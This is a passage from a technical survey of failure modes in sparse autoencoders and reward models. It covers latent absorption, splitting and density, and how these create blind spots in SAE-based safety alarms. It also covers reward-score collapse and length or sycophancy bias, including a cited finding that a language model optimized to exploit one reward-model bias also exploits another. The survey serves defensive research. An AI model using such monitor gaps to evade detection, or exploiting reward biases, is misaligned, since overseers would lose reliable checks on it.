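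Publicly released tools now use this approach. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes SAEs for Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The main penalty in training keeps L0 near a target, and a secondary penalty acts on high-frequency latents. Because training discouraged dense latents, a lack of them in these SAEs is not evidence that Gemma 3 has no dense signals.

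### Stable directions, unstable latents

Both views can be partly right if dense latents span a real subspace but the choice of individual latents within it is arbitrary. The workshop paper *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports that when an SAE is trained from a different random seed, the individual dense latents change but span much the same subspace. Similarly, points on a map can be described with north–south and east–west axes or with two diagonal ones.

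Delisle and Tan found an extreme version of this in 2026, in models where massive activations make one direction dominate the variance. They ranked latents by how much the language model's predictions worsened without them, then looked for a similar decoder vector in SAEs trained from other seeds. On five models, including GPT-2 and Qwen-2.5-7B, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the 50 most important latents had no match, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 latents chosen at random.

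The unstable latents were partly aligned with the dominant direction and reconstructed it together. Suppose an SAE has to reconstruct (10, 0). One latent with decoder vector (1, 0) can do this with an activation of 10. Two latents with vectors (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) can also do it with activations of 8.3 each, because their second entries cancel. TopK doesn't penalize either solution as long as enough latents can be active, so the random seed determines which one the SAE learns. An L1 penalty is lower for the single latent, because the activations sum to 10 instead of 16.7. Adding such a penalty on GPT-2 raised the share of the top 50 latents with a match from 6.4% to 94.9%, while sparsity and error changed by less than 1%.

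The cancellation also explains why these latents seemed important. If one of the two is missing, the other writes an unwanted 6.7 into the second entry. On four models, removing only the part of a latent's output outside the dominant direction caused 88% to 100% of the damage. A large effect from deleting a latent is therefore weak evidence that the latent represents something the model uses. Sun and colleagues' entropy test avoids this problem because it changes the language model's own activation rather than the SAE's reconstruction.

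Delisle and Tan selected latents by direction, not by how often they fire, so their results apply only partly to dense latents. On Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the unstable latents fired almost only on the first token. They found no such instability on the two Gemma 2 models they tested. Sun and colleagues' classes come mainly from Gemma 2 2B, so dense latents on other models may be less consistent than Sun and colleagues' study suggests.

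### Dense latents as alarms

Even a dense latent with a clear meaning makes a poor alarm for a rare event. Suppose a latent fires on 30% of tokens and the event occurs on one token in 10,000. In 10,000 tokens there are 3,000 alarms and one event, so at most one alarm in 3,000 is correct, even if the latent never misses. In general,

share of correct alarms ≤ event frequency / alarm frequency

If the latent fired on more than 2 tokens in 10,000, fewer than half of its alarms would be correct. Counting whole answers instead of tokens makes the problem worse. If firings were independent, a latent that fires on 30% of tokens would fire at least once in nearly every answer of 20 tokens or more.

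An operator can raise the threshold so that only unusually high values trigger the alarm. If the alarm then sounds on 0.1% of tokens, up to one alarm in 10 can be correct. This works only if the event produces some of the latent's highest values, and there is no reason to expect that of a latent that tracks position in the text.

Firing frequency also depends on the text, so a latent that is sparse in training data can be dense in deployment. Dorrell applied an SAE trained on English web text to other datasets. One latent fired on occasional French loanwords in the original data but across much of French Wikipedia. Suppose a latent is used to detect an event that occurs on one token in 10,000. If the latent's firing frequency rises from 0.01% to 10% of tokens, the highest possible share of correct alarms falls from 100% to 0.1%. Operators should therefore measure frequencies on the traffic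 they intend to monitor.

### The cost of discarding them

A dense latent that is useless as an alarm by itself can still make another alarm more accurate. Suppose a latent for weapons fires on 10 tokens in 10,000, and the model is giving instructions on one of those 10. Suppose also that a dense latent fires whenever the model gives instructions and on 30% of other tokens. Requiring both latents to fire would keep the real case and reduce the false alarms from 9 to about 2.7, raising the share of correct alarms from 10% to 27%.

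Removing dense latents from the SAE's output removes their directions from the reconstruction, so any later tool that reads the reconstruction loses that information. Hiding them from the reviewer's list avoids this. Delisle and Tan similarly excluded latents aligned with the dominant direction from their importance ranking but kept them in the SAE, which left the reconstruction unchanged. They excluded 0.7% to 3.9% of live latents. On the models they tested, 77.5% to 96% of the new top 50 latents had a match in SAEs from other seeds. The new ranking was also more useful for steering. On Pythia-1.4B, latents chosen from it changed the model's preference between "is" and "are" as intended in 31.9% of cases, compared with none for the original ranking.

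Dense latents also affect how developers should score an SAE. Suppose the 100 dense latents of SAE B have an interpretability score of 0.1 and the other 9,900 have a score of 0.7. The plain average is 0.69. But dense latents account for 30 of the 50 latents active on an average token, so most of the latents a person sees firing would be hard to interpret. Weighting each score by firing frequency reflects this better, giving 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.34. In Smith and colleagues' comparison of SAEs, the plain averages had no clear pattern, but the weighted averages fell for most SAE types as L0 rose.

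The score must also account for how strongly a latent fires. Gao and colleagues used a test that needed little compute and measured only whether a pattern in the text predicted that a latent was on. The latents of their SAE with k = 512 scored as easy to explain on this test because many were on almost all the time.

Weighting by frequency makes rare latents almost irrelevant to the score, which is a drawback for safety monitoring. In SAE B, a latent that fires once per million tokens would have a weight of one in 50 million, compared with one in 10,000 in the plain average. Developers who rely on such a latent to detect a rare behavior need to test it individually.

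## Duplicated, split and absorbed latents

A latent can fire at a normal rate and still be a poor detector because other latents share its concept, which can happen in three easily confused ways. Duplicated latents detect and write nearly the same direction, so they fire on the same tokens. Feature splitting divides a concept among narrower latents that fire on different tokens, as when algebra and geometry each have a latent but mathematics has none. In feature absorption, a mathematics latent exists and seems to work, but it does not fire on geometry because the geometry latent fires instead.

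### Near-identical copies

Suppose two latents have the same encoder vector, offset and decoder vector, and a concept is present with strength 6. The SAE rebuilds the concept exactly if the two values add up to 6. An L1 penalty is 6λ whether the values are 6 and 0, 5 and 1, or 3 and 3, so removing the extra copy doesn't lower it. A penalty on the number of active latents rises from λ to 2λ when both copies fire. A TopK SAE has no such penalty, but the second copy takes one of the k places, so the SAE loses what another latent would have rebuilt.

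Exact copies always have equal values, so each has a value of 3 here. If an alarm sounds when a latent exceeds 4, neither copy triggers it, although a single latent with a value of 6 would trigger it and give the same reconstruction. Adding the copies' values before applying the threshold solves the problem, but only if the operator knows about both copies. Setting the threshold from a latent's own range of values would also avoid it. The risk is greatest when many latents share one threshold, as in the GPT-4o monitoring study.

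Copies can also mislead researchers who test whether a concept matters by setting its latent to zero. Suppose a model refuses a request whenever the concept's strength is above 2. If researchers set one of two copies to zero, the other still supplies a strength of 3, so the model refuses and the concept seems irrelevant. Setting both copies to zero stops the refusal.

True copies seem to be uncommon. Sun and colleagues found opposite pairs but no copies, and they checked every latent in the SAE, so the result also counts against copies among sparse latents. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared each latent's decoder vector with its nearest neighbour's in SAEs with 65,536 latents on Gemma-2-2B, and found an average cosine of 0.33, where 1 would be an exact copy. Random directions in the same space would average about 0.09, so the latents overlap more than chance would predict, but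 most are far from being duplicates. A minority could still be copies, since the average would also be 0.33 if 5% of latents had a neighbour at 0.99 and the rest averaged 0.30.

### Latents that change with the random seed

Two SAEs trained on the same activations often differ in many of their latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed for their starting weights. In SAEs with about 131,000 latents, trained on part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the latents were shared across different seeds. They found that latents depended on the seed in three language models, on two datasets and with several types of SAE. TopK SAEs varied more between seeds than ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, even at the same sparsity.

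Small SAEs can be much more consistent. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment with two SAEs of 3,072 latents each, in which 94% of the latents in one SAE had a decoder vector with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to a decoder vector in the other. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because the experiments used different models and SAE sizes and may have used different matching rules.

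The latents that fail to recur may matter less than their number suggests. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compared SAEs across seeds, models, layers and sizes. Stable latents carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. Unstable ones had little individual effect and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text. Like dense latents, they changed from run to run but together covered much the same subspace. Delisle and Tan found unstable latents that seemed important, but these are only an apparent exception because much of their importance came from cancellation.

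A monitor's labels therefore do not carry over to a retrained SAE. If the 30% figure held for a list of 20 safety latents, about 6 would have a counterpart after retraining. The concepts that the others tracked might still be detectable from combinations of latents, but someone would have to find and label those combinations.

In *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Martin-Linares and Ling (2026) tried to build a reusable set of latents. They trained a Matryoshka SAE, kept the general latents that contributed most to the language model's predictions, froze their encoder vectors and retrained everything else. They repeated this for seven rounds, and 197 latents were selected in both of the last two. When they froze the same number of random encoder vectors instead, training gradually stopped using them, so the selected ones were useful. But the selected latents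 survived partly because the procedure carried their encoder vectors forward, so the experiment does not show that independent runs would find them. Each retraining also changed the offsets and decoder vectors, so the same latent can have a different threshold afterward.

### Splitting

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a simple case of splitting in an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, where one latent responded to tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another to tokens that start with a capital "L". They measured splitting by training a classifier on the single best latent for a concept, then on the best two, and so on. If adding a latent raised the F1 score by more than 0.03, they counted that latent as part of a split. For the letter L, the second latent added about 0.08, and each later one added less than 0.01.

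Chanin and colleagues do not consider such splits serious, because both latents are easy to find and understand. But a monitor needs all the parts. If a concept is divided into four equally common parts and the reviewer has labelled three, the monitor misses a quarter of cases. Splitting also makes rare concepts harder to track. A concept that occurs on one token in a million might be divided equally among ten latents, each firing on one token in 10 million. Over a window of 10 million tokens, each would have a 37% chance of not firing and so looking dead.

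Finer latents do not necessarily reflect finer concepts in the model. Shi and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial data with exactly two features, each a cloud of points in 100 dimensions. At every sparsity penalty weight up to about 7, a randomly constructed SAE with 1,000 latents had a lower total of reconstruction error and sparsity penalty than the best possible SAE with two. The SAE's objective can therefore reward splitting a feature that has no finer parts. In GPT-2 small, they found that the order of two names in a sentence, a property with only two values, was spread over at least ten latents. Each fired on a small set of prompts with no obvious common meaning.

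### Why absorption lowers the loss

Absorption can occur when one concept always implies another, as the word "short" implies "starts with S". Chanin and colleagues proved that an SAE can then lower its sparsity penalty, without any reconstruction error, by leaving the general latent inactive when the specific concept is present.

Let u be the direction of the general concept and v the direction of the specific one. Both have length 1, they are orthogonal, and each concept has strength 1 when present. The SAE uses ReLU with no offsets, and δ, between 0 and 1, is the degree of absorption:

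general latent: encoder u − δv, decoder u

specific latent: encoder v, decoder v + δu

With δ = 0, each latent detects and writes its own concept. As δ increases, the specific concept suppresses the general latent, and the specific latent writes the missing part of u instead. If both concepts are present, the activation is u + v, and the general latent's pre-activation is

(u − δv)·(u + v) = 1 − δ

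The specific latent's value is 1, so the reconstruction is

(1 − δ)u + (v + δu) = u + v

The δ terms cancel, which makes the reconstruction exact for every δ.

| Concepts present | General latent | Specific latent | Reconstruction error | Sum of values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 − δ | 1 | 0 | 2 − δ |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the general concept appears alone on 20% of tokens and together with the specific one on 5%, the average L1 penalty is

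λ × (0.20 + 0.05 × (2 − δ))

This falls from 0.30λ without absorption to 0.25λ with full absorption. At δ = 1, the general latent never activates when the specific concept is present.

The proof only compares SAEs within this family, so it does not show that the best possible SAE would absorb, as Shi and colleagues point out. They also note that the decoder vectors can have any length. The decoder vector v + δu gets longer as δ increases, so the specific latent can contribute more to the reconstruction without a higher value. Fixing all decoder vectors at length 1 does not remove the incentive to absorb, however. The specific latent's value then has to rise to √(1 + δ²), but the sum of the two values still falls from 2 to 1.41. Jin and colleagues reach the same conclusion with decoder vectors of length 1.

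Under TopK, only full absorption frees a slot among the active latents, because a general latent with a small positive value still counts as active. Chanin and colleagues nevertheless saw a clear absorption pattern in a BatchTopK SAE trained on artificial data with 12 concepts. An SAE trained with an L1 penalty on four concepts learned each one perfectly when they occurred independently. When one concept occurred only together with another, absorption appeared, but the latents for the other two concepts were unaffected.

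Absorption was only partial when the general concept's strength varied. The general latent had a value of 1.00 when its concept appeared alone at full strength, but 0.22 when the specific concept was also present. When both were present and the general concept was slightly weaker, at 0.75, its latent did not activate. Partial absorption also occurred when the specific concept appeared without the general one 5% of the time, so the specific concept does not always have to imply the general one for absorption to occur.

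### First letters in Gemma-2-2B

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in language models using a task with known answers. They prompted Gemma-2-2B to name the first letter of a word and trained linear probes to read that letter from the activations. They then checked which latents in Google DeepMind's public SAEs for the model could do the same. No SAE had letter latents that identified the letter as well as the probes did. Letter latents tended to have few false alarms but many misses in SAEs with a low L0, and more false alarms but fewer misses in SAEs with a high L0.

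One latent appeared to detect words that start with S and reached an F1 score of 0.81. It fired on most such words but not on "short", although the model could spell that word and a probe correctly classified its first letter. A latent for the word "short" fired instead. Its decoder vector had a cosine of 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount along that direction.

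To check that the model used this contribution, the researchers set each latent to zero and measured the model's raw score for the correct letter minus the average for the wrong letters. Zeroing the "short" latent lowered this difference by more than 6, while no other latent changed it by as much as 0.5. The large effect disappeared when they removed the probe's direction from the latent before zeroing it. This is strong evidence that the "short" latent had absorbed the letter.

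To measure how common absorption was, they used four steps:

1. Find the latent for each letter, or the group of latents if the letter is split.
2. Collect the words on which all of these latents are silent but the probe is correct.
3. Estimate how much each active latent contributes to the model's answer.
4. Count a case of absorption if one latent's contribution exceeds every other's by at least 1.0 and its cosine with the probe is above 0.025.

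The absorption rate is the number of such cases divided by the number of words that the probe classifies correctly. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including L1 and TopK SAEs on other models. According to Shi and colleagues, the average rate reached about 35%. The rate was higher in SAEs with more latents and in SAEs with fewer latents active at once.

These rates are probably too low, because the measure ignores partial absorption and cases where several latents together absorb a feature. But Chanin and colleagues chose the cutoffs by inspection and did not estimate how often the measure wrongly counts something as absorption. The measure also works only up to about layer 17 of the model's 26, because the letter information then moves to a different token.

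Absorption rates also vary greatly between models. With BatchTopK SAEs of the same size and sparsity, Jin and colleagues measured about 19% on Gemma-2-2B and 15% on Llama-3-8B, but only 0.7% on Qwen3-8B. All these figures concern spelling, so the rates for concepts such as deception or weapons are unknown.

### A safety latent with a gap

Suppose an SAE has a general latent for instructions on making dangerous chemicals and a specific latent for nerve agents. An operator sets an alarm at 0.5 on the general latent and tests it on 1,000 passages of dangerous instructions, 20 of which concern nerve agents. With δ = 0.8, the result is:

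| Passages | General latent | Specific latent | Alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 980 on other dangerous chemicals | 1 | 0 | 980 |
| 20 on nerve agents | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| Harmless text | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The alarm catches 98% of the dangerous passages with no false alarms, but it misses every passage on nerve agents. Reading the passages where the general latent fires most strongly would not reveal the problem, because all of them are correct examples. Checking the reconstruction would not reveal it either, because the reconstruction is perfect.

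The SAE still detects nerve agents, so an operator who monitored both latents would miss nothing. But a reviewer might label the specific latent "organophosphates", a group of chemicals that includes many pesticides, and leave it off the list of safety latents. Similarly, "the word short" is an accurate label for the latent in Gemma-2-2B, but nobody would look there for the letter S.

The gap appears only where the SAE has learned a specific latent, which happens for cases that were common enough in the training data. A new type of nerve agent without its own latent might still trigger the general alarm, even though the well-known ones do not. A linear probe that reads the direction u from the raw activation would give 1 in both rows of dangerous passages, because absorption changes the SAE, not the model's activations.

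### Hedging in small SAEs

An SAE with too few latents has the opposite problem, called hedging, in which it merges related concepts into one latent. The reconstruction loss causes hedging, whereas the pressure for sparsity causes absorption. Shi and colleagues report that hedging gets worse as the SAE gets smaller.

To see why, suppose the SAE has a latent for u but none for v, and that among 100 tokens, u appears alone on 20 and together with v on 5. If the latent writes only u, the squared error is 1 on each of the 5 tokens, or 5 in total. If it writes u + 0.2v, the error is 0.04 on each of the 20 tokens and 0.64 on each of the 5, or 4 in total. The mixed latent has a lower loss, although it writes 0.2v on 20 tokens where v is absent.

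Hedging can cause false alarms in a monitor. If the encoder also mixes the concepts, a latent labelled "weapons" might respond to military history as well. A larger SAE can give each concept its own latent, but its additional, more specific latents can absorb general ones. Sparsity involves a similar trade-off. Shi and colleagues cite evidence that a low L0 also mixes related concepts. Mixtures are not always clearly errors, because the language model itself may combine concepts that usually occur together.

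### Reconstructing with general latents alone

Matryoshka SAEs penalize absorption by reconstructing each activation first with a small group of latents and then with larger groups. Suppose the small group includes the general latent but not the specific one. When both concepts are present, the small group's reconstruction is (1 − δ)u, and its squared error is 1 + δ². Absorption therefore adds δ² to the loss on those tokens and reduces the L1 penalty by λδ. The total is lowest at δ = λ/2. With λ = 0.1, the general latent would have a value of 0.95 when the specific concept is present, instead of 0.

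This protection depends on the two latents being in different groups. If both are in the smallest group, every reconstruction includes the specific latent, and training penalizes absorption no more than it would in an ordinary SAE. The small groups are also small SAEs themselves, so they may be prone to hedging. Martin-Linares and Ling note that Matryoshka SAEs can still contain redundant latents, and that the additional reconstructions increase the compute needed for training.

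### Penalizing similar latents

OrtSAE penalizes cosine similarity between decoder vectors. With full absorption in the example above, the specific latent's decoder vector has a cosine of 0.71 with the general one, so the penalty would discourage full absorption. But the "short" latent had a cosine of only 0.12 with the direction for S, and Chanin and colleagues report values of 0.05 to 0.15 for most absorbing latents. The penalty might not remove such small overlaps, and a latent that fires strongly can still absorb the general feature through them.

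Jin and colleagues' method, C2R, also considers how latents fire across a whole batch of tokens. For each latent i, it finds the latent j with the most similar decoder vector and adds

ρ² × (‖zᵢ‖ + ‖zⱼ‖)

to the loss. Here ρ is the cosine between the two decoder vectors, or zero if it is negative, and ‖zᵢ‖ is the length of the list of latent i's values across the batch.

Consider a batch in which the general concept appears alone on 20 tokens and with the specific one on 5, with decoder vectors of length 1:

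| | Sum of values, as in an L1 penalty | ‖zᵢ‖ + ‖zⱼ‖ | ρ² | C2R penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No absorption | 30 | 7.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Full absorption | 27.1 | 7.6 | 0.5 | 3.8 |

Absorption lowers an L1 penalty but raises the C2R penalty, which also discourages splitting. If one latent fires with value 1 on four tokens, its list of activations has Euclidean length 2, but two latents that cover two tokens each have a total length of 2.83. Copies that fire together have the same total length as a single latent, so only the factor ρ² discourages them.

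Jin and colleagues' theoretical guarantee holds only above a certain level of absorption, where the sum of lengths increases with absorption. In their test, 88.1% of absorbing pairs were above that level, and the others absorbed little. C2R might also push apart distinct concepts that happen to have similar directions.

### Measured gains and costs

Jin and colleagues trained each type of SAE five times on Gemma-2-2B, with 65,536 latents and an average of 100 active per token. Fidelity is 1 if replacing the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions leaves the model's predictions unchanged, and 0 if it harms them as much as setting the activations to zero.

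| SAE | Absorption rate | Latents per letter | Average cosine with nearest latent | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 19.1% | 1.10 | 0.33 | 0.962 |
| Matryoshka | 3.6% | 1.07 | 0.19 | 0.960 |
| OrtSAE | 8.2% | 1.06 | 0.10 | 0.962 |
| BatchTopK with C2R | 6.6% | 1.04 | 0.10 | 0.963 |

All three remedies reduced absorption substantially. The difference between OrtSAE and C2R is within measurement uncertainty. The evidence on splitting is weak because 1.10 latents per letter means only 28.5 latents for 26 letters, compared with 27 for C2R. OrtSAE and C2R brought the average cosine close to the 0.09 expected for random directions. OrtSAE left 4.6% of latents dead, while the others left less than 1%.

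Matryoshka SAEs had roughly half as much absorption as C2R, with a small loss of fidelity, about 0.002. Jin and colleagues prefer C2R because of that loss, but a developer who wants reliable alarms might reasonably accept it. The two methods were closer on Llama-3-8B, with absorption rates of 3.5% for Matryoshka and 4.1% for C2R, and on Qwen3-8B C2R had the lower rate, 0.2% compared with 0.3%. None of the methods eliminated absorption, and an average rate of 3.6% could still include every example of one dangerous case.

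### Tree-structured SAEs

*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) builds the relation between general and specific concepts into the SAE. Each specific latent can have a general latent as its parent, and it may fire only on tokens where the parent fires. This prevents the full absorption in Chanin and colleagues' proof from occurring between the two latents, because silencing the parent would also silence the specific latent. Partial absorption is still possible, because the parent's value only has to be above zero. In the chemicals example, a parent value of 0.2 would satisfy the rule but not trigger the alarm.

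Two latents can fire together without being related. For example, a latent for times and dates was weakly active whenever a latent for words such as "Republican" and "Democrat" fired. Cao and colleagues therefore also check whether both decoder vectors point towards the specific concept. Many more pairs passed this stricter test in Tree SAEs than in other SAEs, though some Tree SAE pairs still failed.

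On GPT-2 small, Tree SAEs had about as little absorption and splitting as Matryoshka SAEs and reconstructed activations better than both Matryoshka and TopK SAEs. In the same experiments, the Matching Pursuit SAE reconstructed activations best but did worse than TopK on both absorption and splitting, so reconstruction is a poor guide to these faults.

The main drawback of Tree SAEs is that many latents die, because a latent under a rarely active parent has few chances to fire. Cao and colleagues use a version of AuxK and periodically move dead latents to parents that are more active or have larger errors, but they report that many still die. The tree also makes specific latents depend on general ones. If a parent misses 5% of the cases of a specific concept, the latent below it must miss them too. A specific latent with three such latents above it, each missing a different 5%, would miss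 at least 15% of its cases, however well its own encoder vector detects the concept.

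## Reward models whose scores stop carrying information

A reward model has a single output, the score r, whereas an SAE has thousands of latents that can fail one at a time. Researchers use "collapse" for several faults in that score. The score can take the same values for every prompt, barely vary between answers, follow length or tone instead of quality, or keep rising while the answers get worse. These faults have different causes, so a fix for one may not help with another.

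The standard training loss for a pair of answers to the same prompt is −log σ(gap), where the gap is the preferred answer's score minus the other's. The size of its slope is σ(−gap), which is 0.5 when the two scores are equal and 0.12 when the preferred answer is 2 points ahead. The loss depends on which answer people preferred but not on how good either answer was.

### The same scores for every prompt

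Some training sets rank several answers to each prompt instead of two. Training then maximizes the sum of a utility U over all pairs:

Σ U(rᵢ − rⱼ), for every pair in which answer i ranks above answer j

The standard loss corresponds to U = log σ. Suppose that scores must lie between 0 and 1, and that the reward model is flexible enough to give each answer the score that maximizes the sum. The sum depends only on the scores and their order, so the best scores are the same for every prompt with the same number of answers.

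Take four answers and U(x) = log x. The best answer gets 1 and the worst gets 0. By symmetry, the other two get 1 − a and a. Maximizing the sum of the logarithms means maximizing the product of the six gaps:

a² (1 − a)² (1 − 2a)

Setting the slope to zero gives 5a² − 5a + 1 = 0, so a is 0.276. The four scores are 1, 0.724, 0.276 and 0, whatever the question. One right answer and three wrong ones to a factual question get these scores, and so do four good poems written for the same request. If four answers to a question about explosives are all dangerous, the least dangerous one still scores 1.

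A prompt-aware fix uses a different utility for different kinds of prompts. With U(x) = x, the sum is 3r₁ + r₂ − r₃ − 3r₄, which is largest when the scores are 1, 1, 0 and 0. The standard loss gives the same scores on this range. The linear utility suits questions whose answers are either right or wrong, while the logarithm suits open-ended requests. But someone has to sort the prompts, and the scores are still misleading if three of the four answers are correct.

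The argument describes the result of training a reward model until its scores are optimal. A model whose training stops earlier, or that is too small to fit each prompt separately, may never reach that result.

### Scores that cannot be compared across prompts

The pairwise loss also stays the same when all scores for one prompt shift by the same amount. Suppose two good answers to one prompt score 1 and 0, while two harmful answers to another prompt score 6 and 5. The reward model can rank both pairs correctly, yet a reviewer who reads the lowest-scoring half would see only the good answers.

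Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, measured how much this matters when someone selects answers from many prompts at once. They trained reward models on groups of four rated answers, and gave some of the models an extra loss term that matched each prompt's average score to its average human rating. They then pooled the answers to 1,123 new prompts and kept the 30% with the highest scores.

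At 1.7 billion parameters, the models without the extra term ranked 76.1% of same-prompt pairs correctly, compared with 75.3% for the models with it. But the models without the term selected answers that were rated an average of 0.118 points lower on a scale from 0 to 4. Choosing models by the usual accuracy test would therefore have meant choosing the ones that were worse at selecting answers.

The per-prompt shifts in existing reward models do carry some information. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski took six public reward models and subtracted each prompt's average score, estimated from separate reference answers, from the scores of its answers. This left every same-prompt ranking unchanged but lowered the average rating of the selected answers by 0.07 to 0.33 points. Three of the six had been trained on pairs, so they had learned something about which prompts had better answers even though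 their loss did not require it.

Comparisons between prompts were still the main weakness. With the original scores, better choices between prompts could have added 0.36 to 0.48 points to the selected answers' average rating. Correcting the order of answers to the same prompt could have added only about 0.04 to 0.06 more. The ratings measured helpfulness, so the figures may differ for a monitor that looks for harm.

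### Accurate scores that barely vary

A reward model can rank every pair of answers correctly and still be of little use for training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains this with reward variance, which measures how much the scores differ among the answers a particular language model is likely to give. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two answers drawn at random from that model. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so it can be perfect even when reward variance is low.

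Suppose a language model gives one of two answers to a prompt, and the better answer has probability p. In a simple version of reinforcement learning, the gradient that makes this answer more likely is

p × (1 − p) × gap

With p = 0.5, the gradient is 0.25 if the scores differ by 1, and 0.0025 if they differ by 0.01. The ranking is correct in both cases, but learning starts 100 times more slowly in the second. Multiplying all scores by 100 would fix this example, but it would not help if the scores already covered a wide range and only those of the likely answers were close together.

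Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as

(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

If the variance is 1,000 times lower, this minimum time is 10 times longer. The bound applies to the true reward as well as the reward model's own score.

They tested the idea by training Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, with seven reward signals. A public reward model called ArmoRM stood in for true human preferences. The researchers put all the signals on the same scale before comparing them:

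| Reward signal | Reward variance | Accuracy on the language model's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Five trained reward models | 0.31 to 0.63 | 59% to 66% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.26 | 100% |
| ArmoRM with the same rankings but smaller gaps | 0.11 | 100% |

The perfectly accurate signal with the smallest gaps improved the true reward significantly more slowly than less accurate ones. In the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), one of the trained reward models worked better than ArmoRM itself. Across the six signals other than ArmoRM, the correlation with the gain in true reward after one epoch was 0.83 for variance and −0.28 for accuracy on the model's own answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. There were only six signals, and one was built to separate accuracy from variance, so the exact correlations matter less than the finding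 that accuracy is not enough.

A reward model needs accuracy as well as high variance. In a second experiment, training with the highest-variance reward model raised that model's score the most, but the model was inaccurate and the true reward did not rise with it. The best reward model also differed between language models, because each language model gives different answers and so the variance of the scores differs too.

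Low variance in scores matters less when a developer only uses them to rank answers. A perfectly accurate reward model gives the best answer the highest score, however small the gaps between scores. In practice, though, noise easily reverses small gaps.

The variance of reward scores can also fall during training. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, report that reward models often give nearly identical scores to all answers to a prompt, especially late in reinforcement learning, when the answers become more alike. Similar scores may then be correct, and they indicate a fault only if the answers still differ in quality.

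### Scores that follow length and style

A reward model's scores can vary widely and still depend on the wrong thing. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) tested how much reward models use the question by deleting it and scoring the solution alone. This generally changed the scores less than removing parts of the solution did. The paper concludes that reward models rely more on whether a solution is coherent and complete than on understanding the question. However, a solution often reveals the question, so a small change in score does not prove that the reward model ignored it. A stricter test would pair a coherent solution with the wrong question.

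Dependence on length is easier to measure. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, divided the pairs in RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, by whether the preferred answer was longer or shorter than the other:

| Reward model | Correct when the preferred answer is longer | Correct when it is shorter |
|---|---|---|
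| GRM (2 billion parameters) | 89.9% | 89.3% |
| FsfairX (7 billion) | 95.1% | 77.9% |
| INF (70 billion) | 96.7% | 95.7% |

FsfairX also did worse when the preferred answer had fewer exclamation marks, with 71.1% correct compared with 90.8% when it had more. The two groups of pairs may differ in difficulty, but GRM and INF had only small gaps on length, so difficulty alone probably doesn't explain FsfairX's result.

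In one example, FsfairX scored two explanations of why leaves change color in autumn. A long, neatly formatted answer that invented an "autumn hormone" scored −3.0312, and a short, correct one scored −3.0468. The difference of 0.0156 is the smallest step between numbers of this size in bfloat16, a format that many neural networks use, so rounding alone could have put the incorrect answer ahead.

Other cues are related to length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews evidence that reward models give higher scores to otherwise identical answers that are worded more confidently, and can score cautious correct answers below confident wrong ones. It also cites an experiment on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. Answers that exploited a reward model's preference for length had nearly the same internal representations in that model as answers that exploited its preference for sycophancy.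 A detector trained on one kind also worked on the other, and a language model optimized to exploit only one preference also exploited the other more. Removing one bias may therefore lead the language model to exploit another during training.

Correcting a reward model's bias toward long answers can also make it penalize them unfairly. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found signs of such overcorrection in recent reward models trained to have no length bias. It used a probe for length to adjust the scores. On one 8-billion-parameter model, the adjustments were below 10% for shorter answers but reached 20% for long ones. A developer who tests only for a preference for long answers would miss this kind of penalty.

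### Neurons that track style

Shinoda and colleagues also looked for the neurons responsible for these biases. They measured five style features in each answer: length, number of paragraphs, exclamation marks, bold text, and overlap with the words of the prompt. They then correlated each feature with every neuron's activation at the last token and selected the neurons with the strongest positive and negative correlations. Most of these neurons were in early layers. To reduce their influence, they fixed each selected neuron at its median activation when scoring new answers.

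The edit changed less than 2% of neurons and had little direct effect. When the preferred answer was shorter, FsfairX's accuracy rose only from 77.93% to 78.02%. Subtracting points for length raised it to 85.1%, but lowered accuracy from 95.1% to 93.5% when the preferred answer was longer. The neuron edit avoided this trade-off on FsfairX mostly because it changed very little.

Editing the reward models helped more when the researchers used them to choose training data for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The edit raised the trained model's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 37.5% to 41.9% with GRM and from 37.8% to 39.5% with FsfairX. The selected neurons therefore seem to have some influence on scores, but a neuron that correlates with length may also carry useful information.

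The researchers selected these neurons for what they track rather than how often they fire, so the neurons are neither dead nor dense in the sense used for SAE latents. A reward model's score that barely varies resembles a dead latent in that it produces almost no gradient, but this slows learning in the language model training on those scores, not in the reward model. A dead latent cannot learn, whereas a reward model with equal scores still gets a strong gradient from the pairwise loss.

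A reward score that rises with answer length on every prompt gives little information about a rare danger, much like a latent that fires on most tokens. This is only an analogy, because a reward model scores every answer. Its output therefore has no activation frequency, and a penalty on frequency could not fix it.

### When the score rises and quality falls

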